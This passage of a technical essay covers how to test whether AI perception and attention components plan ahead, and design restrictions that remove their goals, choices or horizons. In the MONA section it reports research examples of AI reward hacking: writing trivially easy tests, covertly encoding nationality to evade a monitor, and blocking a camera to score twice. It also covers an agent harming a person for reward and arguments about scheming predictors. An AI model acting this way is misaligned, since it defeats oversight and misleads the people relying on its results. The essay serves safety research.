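A card puzzle built like the XOR problem would add the missing observation. Six cards lie face down: two red coins, two blue coins, a red hint and a blue hint. The backs show which card is which, and the positions change on every trial. For each colour, the system must say whether the two coins landed differently. Each hint gives the right answer for its colour 60 per cent of the time, and each correct answer earns 1 point.

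With one look, opening a hint earns 1.1 on average and opening a coin earns 1.0. With two looks, opening both coins of one colour earns 1.5 and opening both hints earns 1.2. A greedy selector therefore starts with a hint in both cases, while a far-sighted one starts with a coin if it has two looks. The test has five steps:

1. **Change the options.** Raise the blue hint's reliability to 80 per cent and allow one look. A greedy selector switches to the blue hint, but a fixed rule that ignores reliability does not.
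2. **Change the number of looks.** Allow one look and then two, with everything else the same, and record which card the system opens first.
3. **Probe for the second look.** Record the activity before the first look and train a probe to predict the second card. Train the same probe on the raw input and on a network with random weights.
4. **Patch the second look.** Take a trial in which the system would open a red coin. Replace the activity for one blue coin with activity from a trial in which the system opened that coin second. Then measure whether the system becomes more likely to start with the other blue coin, whose activity is unchanged. Repeat with random patterns, and with only one look allowed, when a later look should have no influence.
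5. **Change the reward.** Pay 2 for a correct red answer and 1 for a blue one, then swap the payments. A goal-sensitive selector changes colour. Its belief stays the same because the payments carry no information about how the coins landed.

The probe provides the weakest evidence in this puzzle. Once the system has settled on red, its second card follows from its first, so a probe might predict the second card just by detecting a preference for red. Patching is more informative, but a learned policy could also pass that test if it stored its intended second card and used it when choosing the first. To distinguish such a policy from a planner, researchers would have to check whether the system represents competing pairs of looks, as in the Sokoban network with two routes.

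| Selector | First card with two looks | Effect of patching the second look | Competing pairs inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | whatever the rule specifies | none | none |
| Greedy selector | a hint | none | none |
| Learned multi-step policy | a coin | possible | none |
| Lookahead planner | a coin | first card changes | both pairs active until one wins |

Changing the reward gives a separate result for every row. This test can be run without retraining only if the component receives the rewards as input. Otherwise, researchers must retrain it with the rewards swapped. A different choice would then show that the reward shaped the policy during training, not that the component responds to goals when it runs.

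Testing the system with a restriction it hasn't seen in training would add some evidence about how it handles unfamiliar cases. Suppose that in training the system sometimes encounters a locked hint, which it can't open, but never a locked coin. If a test then locks one red coin, opening the other red coin is useless. A planner that has learned what locks do should start with blue, while a system following a stored habit may still start with red.

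For an image model, the cards could be regions of a photograph. The experimenter would have to leave the contents of those regions out of the first view altogether, because a model may still be able to use them when they are shrunk. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied errors that three models corrected after a zoom. Even when the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the pixels the model had already received corrected 47 to 73 per cent of these errors, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for enlarging a random region.

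In the eviction version, the system chooses which faces to keep in memory. It should keep a hint if it has room for one face, and both coins of one colour if it has room for two. As with the XOR problem, the rankings that Moschella and colleagues trained their networks to produce can't give both choices. Probing those networks for information about future use would also prove little, because they were built to predict it.

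No published study appears to have tested an image-search, attention or eviction policy by probing for a later selection and then patching its representation. Hassler and colleagues compared their gaze policy with simpler rules by where it looked and how well it performed. Ge and colleagues changed the inputs and stored tokens, but supplied the right region themselves, so their models never had to choose one. *VisualNeedle* (2026) replaced the crops that models requested, which tests whether a model uses what it sees. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) examined which tokens a trained eviction policy kept in Qwen3-4B. The policy dropped spaces and punctuation early, and in some heads it kept mainly the most recent tokens, but these results don't show how it decides what to keep.

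### How the tests can mislead

A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network doesn't plan. The usual probes are linear, so they miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Researchers may also look in the wrong layer, at the wrong moment or for the wrong fact. A planner might represent "the red pair" without representing "the second red coin" as a separate step. The 2024 study of the Sokoban network, for example, found no competing plans in it, but the 2025 study did.

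An intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the component looks ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make the agent act at random, while weak ones might have no effect. Once the team stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A sensing component that replans after each step could undo an edit in the same way, so researchers should measure its next choice as well as the final result.

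A plan may also be in the text a model writes. If an image model writes that it will crop the whole shelf and then zoom in on the label, it can read that sentence at later steps and needn't keep the plan in its internal activity. Researchers could edit the sentence and see whether the crops change. This test also works on closed models if the developer lets users edit the model's written reasoning, whereas probing and patching require access to internal activity, which outside researchers usually have only for open models.

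The other obstacle is the number of components to test. In the 2025 Sokoban study, researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Gemma-2-2B is small for a language model, but Nainani and colleagues calculated that checking every feature at every position of a 100-token text would take about 4 million tests. To avoid this, they first isolated the features that affect the next token, which left 20,000 to 30,000 candidates.

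## Ways to keep sensing and attention components from planning

Planning helps a component only if it has choices to make, something to gain from them, and later steps that depend on earlier ones. Designers can try to remove any of these conditions. They can also let a component plan its observations but remove its reasons to interfere with what it observes.

### Removing the choice

The simplest design gives the component nothing to choose. A program can cut every workshop photograph into the same 36 rectangles and have the model read them all at full resolution. This takes about twice as many patches as reading the shrunken photograph plus one well-chosen crop. That is manageable for a single photograph, but the number of patches grows with the size of the scene, so a full scan would be impractical for weeks of video. A fixed schedule also can't follow up on what it finds. If the salad-making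 robot has to move the bowl to see its knife, no series of camera angles will show it the knife.

The equivalent inside a network is to keep soft attention over the whole input. In a 128,000-token text, each query then attends to roughly 60 times as many tokens as under DeepSeek's sparse attention.

A model can also learn to read small details without zooming. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) zoomed in only while preparing the training data. Their software cropped small regions containing objects, and large "teacher" models wrote questions that could be answered from the crop alone. The teachers answered each question several times, and the software kept only the questions on which they largely agreed. It then paired each question with the full picture, with a box drawn around the cropped region. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model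 on 74,000 of these examples, then tested it on pictures without boxes.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 81.9 per cent on four perception benchmarks, compared with 76.5 per cent for the original model without tools and 79.1 per cent with zooming tools. It was about ten times as fast as models that zoom. Some of the gain may have come from extra training of any kind. On a wider set of 11 benchmarks, reinforcement learning on another group's data raised the original model's average from 62.9 to 66.1 per cent, while training on the zoomed-in questions raised it to 68.1.

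Zooming would still help this model. On 845 questions that Wei and colleagues made in much the same way as their training data, it scored 58.1 per cent from the whole picture and 73.4 per cent when given the right crop. The 15-point gap is smaller than the original model's 25-point gap, but still large.

The method works only if the model receives the relevant detail. Wei and colleagues used full-resolution pictures and point out that zooming adds information when software has already shrunk the picture. If shrinking makes the digits on the workshop pump illegible, training can't recover them. Training also can't replace a web search, because the model can't predict what an unseen document contains.

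The finished model doesn't choose image crops, so it has none to plan. But Wei and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers, and it still reasons in writing before it answers, so this design leaves it with both a goal and the capacity to plan.

### Removing the goal

Designers can keep the task's reward out of a component's training even if the component has to choose what to observe. For example, a selector can maximise information gain instead. In the chemical plant, this selector checks the drum's label no matter how much harm an error about the valve would cause. It is designed to ignore such consequences, but this is also its main drawback.

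Some networks create a similar separation with a stop-gradient, which passes numbers forward unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back. A loss computed after the stop-gradient can't train the parts before it through that connection.

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a world model for agents that control simulated bodies in front of distracting videos. An attention module selects which parts of each frame the model uses to predict the future. Two self-supervised signals, which need no reward or human labels, train the module. One favours features that reveal which action the agent took between consecutive frames, and the other favours features that are more alike in consecutive frames than in unrelated ones. Stop-gradients prevent the model's other losses, including those for reconstructing the image, from training the attention module directly.

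Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. The scores are average total rewards per attempt:

| What trains the attention | Walker, plain background | Walker, random video frames | Cheetah, plain background | Cheetah, random video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised signals only | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 |
| Those signals and all the other losses | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 |
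| The world model's prediction losses only | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 |

When random video frames filled the background, performance collapsed unless the self-supervised signals alone trained the attention. Zhang and colleagues explain that reconstructing the picture rewards attention to whatever fills most of it, here the background. The ablation therefore supports not training attention on reconstruction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of excluding the task's reward.

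Training the attention module to predict reward as well often helped. Without access to the goal, a module trained only on self-supervised signals tends to miss things that matter to the task but that the agent doesn't directly control. Adding reward prediction raised the score from 391 to 789 in a task of reaching a stationary target in front of a continuous video, and from 114 to 304 in a task of catching a ball in a cup.

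The barrier is also incomplete, because the network that produces the visual features still learns from every loss, including one for predicting reward. Those features determine where the attention goes, so reward can influence the attention indirectly.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) used a similar barrier in a robot control system. The system connects a large pretrained network that processes images and language to a small new network that produces motor commands. The small network reads the large one's keys and values, but its gradients can't flow back into the large one. Without the barrier, early training of the small network can damage what the large one has already learned, and the robot may fail to follow instructions. An earlier design without the barrier needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar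 performance on a table-clearing task.

This barrier does even less to remove the goal. Driess and colleagues found that freezing the large network made the robot perform very badly, scoring 0 per cent in one test, because ordinary pretraining had not prepared the network for robotics. They therefore also trained the large network to predict the robot's actions as tokens, and they say the barrier makes sense only with this extra training. The training examples came from robots carrying out tasks, so the large network still learns from goal-directed behaviour. Training on both forms of action adds about 20 per cent to the computation per step, but faster learning more than offsets this.

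Both teams built their barriers to improve performance, and neither tested whether the shielded part planned. Their results show that engineers can isolate one part's training without severely impairing the whole system.

### Removing the horizon

A selector can still benefit from looking ahead after the task's reward is removed. If it is rewarded for the total information it gains over several looks, the reward depends only on its uncertainty at the start and the end, so an early look can be useful by making a later one more informative. In the XOR problem with two looks, this favours starting with coin A, which reveals nothing until the selector also sees coin B. A selector rewarded only for each look's own gain has no reason to prepare for the next look, so it starts with cue C and ends up with far less information.

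Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to recover some of that loss. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the result. For the four pumps, an overseer could approve the wide first crop because it will show which pump has the plate. The model would then learn to make a far-sighted choice, but only one whose purpose the overseer understood.

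Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better code.
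- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
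- **Blocking a camera.** A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the block go in. Agents trained over a long enough horizon pushed one block in front of the camera so that they could score with both. The one-step agent scored with one block, as intended.

The camera experiment is the closest to active perception because the agent gained by interfering with a sensor. But the approval was reliable, since it came from a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well.

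MONA fails if approval depends on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained soon learned to get nationality past the monitor again, because the copy's decisions then scored better. Basing approval for a crop on whether later crops succeed would reintroduce the problem.

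The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either, so its protection depends heavily on how large a step is. Geng and colleagues' camera module outputs 30 positions before it sees any result. If a designer treated the whole path as one step, even one-step training could favour planning within that path.

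A language model may also have already learned to plan from human text or earlier reinforcement learning. One-step training gives no reward for planning, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ability or the habit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept this, and say that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing the resulting behaviour.

Training a component by imitation can also give it foresight. DeepSeek's indexers may copy foresight from the attention they imitate, and the route-planning network LEHD acquired it from example solutions. Researchers can test for any remaining foresight by changing the number of observations available.

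### Removing the incentive to interfere

A system that plans its observations is less worrying if it gains nothing by altering the things it observes. Causal influence diagrams help designers check whether it would gain. A diagram has nodes for the system's action, its score and the relevant parts of the world, with arrows showing what affects what.

Suppose the camera controller in the chemical plant is given a score that measures certainty about whether the valve is open. In a causal diagram of this setup, one arrow runs from the controller's action to the camera's image, and another from the image to the score. If the controller can also operate the valve, arrows also run from the action to the valve's position and from there to the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a theorem that a diagram allows an incentive to control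 some part of the world exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that part, to the score. Here one chain passes through the image and another through the valve's position.

Disconnecting the controller from the valve would break the second chain, but the plant may need the connection for other purposes. A path-specific objective breaks the chain only in the calculation used for training. It scores each action as if the valve had behaved as it would under a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary controller that maximises certainty would close the valve so that it knew the valve's position. Under the path-specific objective, closing the valve reveals nothing about the position it would otherwise have had, so the controller looks at the valve instead.

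Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrated the idea with a simulated agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earned 1 point and a short path earned 10, but a person blocked the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short path. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed took the long path. If random behaviour had already knocked the person into the river, though, this agent took the short path, because its objective gave it no reason to restore the person's position or avoid benefiting from the change.

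In a second experiment, a system recommended articles to simulated users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in their tastes but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change. The method removes a reason to cause harm deliberately, but it doesn't protect against side effects.

It also needs a good causal model. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects. Designers need further assumptions or a simulator, and must specify in advance which parts of the world the system should have no incentive to control. For a moving camera, they might include the positions of nearby objects but forget the robot's own arm. Even with a perfect causal model, the system could plan a long sequence of observations.

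### LawZero's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a system that combines several of these restrictions. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes three pillars of agency: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They want to build a highly intelligent system with limited affordances and very little goal-directedness.

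The design centres on an estimator that gives the probability of a statement. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a false sentence by Ptolemy becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the selection of later models. This prevents developers from training ten selectors shielded by a stop-gradient and keeping the one that earned the most task reward, which a stop-gradient alone would allow.

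The estimator doesn't seek out evidence. If two theories fit the existing data equally well, it averages their predictions rather than looking for an experiment to separate them. In the plant, it would report a 10 per cent chance that the valve is open without requesting use of the camera. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to a theoretical scientist who studies data but plans no experiments, and adds that people could later use its predictions to plan experiments.

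Planning could be moved out of the estimator and into a separate program. That program could use the estimator to predict what each possible observation would reveal, calculate the value of that information and choose an observation. The program would still be a planner, but people could read its code, and the estimator could check each proposed action for likely harm.

A second component, the generator, proposes explanations and directs attention to relevant features of the world. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator needn't be neutral because the estimator evaluates what it produces. This safeguard seems weaker for the choice of what to propose or attend to than for the statements themselves, because the estimator could evaluate every proposed explanation honestly and still give a poor answer if the generator never proposed the right one.

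#### Are agentic predictors rare?

Bengio argues that training is unlikely to produce a scheming estimator by accident. If about 1 in 100 of the available moves in Go are among the best, a random player would choose one of them on each of 100 turns with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that manipulated people would likewise have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, so such predictors should make up a tiny share of all possible predictors.

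Rarity alone proves little, because training regularly finds programs that are very rare among random ones, such as winning Go programs and accurate predictors. The calculation also assumes each good move arises independently by chance, but one compact search procedure can produce many good moves, as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example.

The argument therefore depends on training not tending to favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite its safeguards, on the explicit assumptions that such predictors are rare at the start and that training doesn't strongly favour them. The result doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. They measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, which may differ from what actually happens. The result also applies only to the predictor,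 so it offers no assurance about a planner in the surrounding code.

#### Can a passive system do good science?

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that science works best when the investigator actively seeks information, and that by preventing this, LawZero would fall behind laboratories that let their systems explore. It also argues that observation without causal assumptions or intervention can't distinguish causation from correlation. One reader replied that some assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The response was that a system relying on people's existing causal knowledge would index that knowledge rather than do science.

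The objection about causes goes too far if the training data include experiments people have already carried out, because a passive system can learn from them. The objection is much stronger for questions that nobody has investigated. If no existing photograph shows the pump's serial number legibly, someone has to take another. Letting people choose each new observation may be acceptable for a few important experiments, but it would be very slow for a robot that needs a new view every second.

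### Comparing the options

| Option | What it removes | Main cost | How planning could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scan | choice of observations | grows with the scene and can't follow up | in the program that wrote the schedule |
| Soft attention over everything | selection of what to read | much more computation on long inputs | elsewhere in the network |
| Single-look distillation | choice of crops | needs full-resolution input and still misses details | in the model's reasoning |
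| Information-only objective | sensitivity to stakes | may observe things that don't matter | total information rewards looking ahead |
| Stop-gradient with self-supervision | direct training on task reward | can miss things that matter only to the task | through shared features or choice of model |
| Imitation | training on later results | limited by what it copies | copied foresight |
| Reward for each look's own gain | credit for later looks | misses looks that only help later | foresight from earlier training |
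| MONA | credit for later rewards | loses strategies the overseer can't recognise | earlier training, or planning within one step |
| Path-specific objective | incentive to control chosen parts of the world | needs a reliable causal model | the system can still plan its observations |
| Scientist AI | goals and most actions | doesn't seek new evidence by itself | in the generator or surrounding code |
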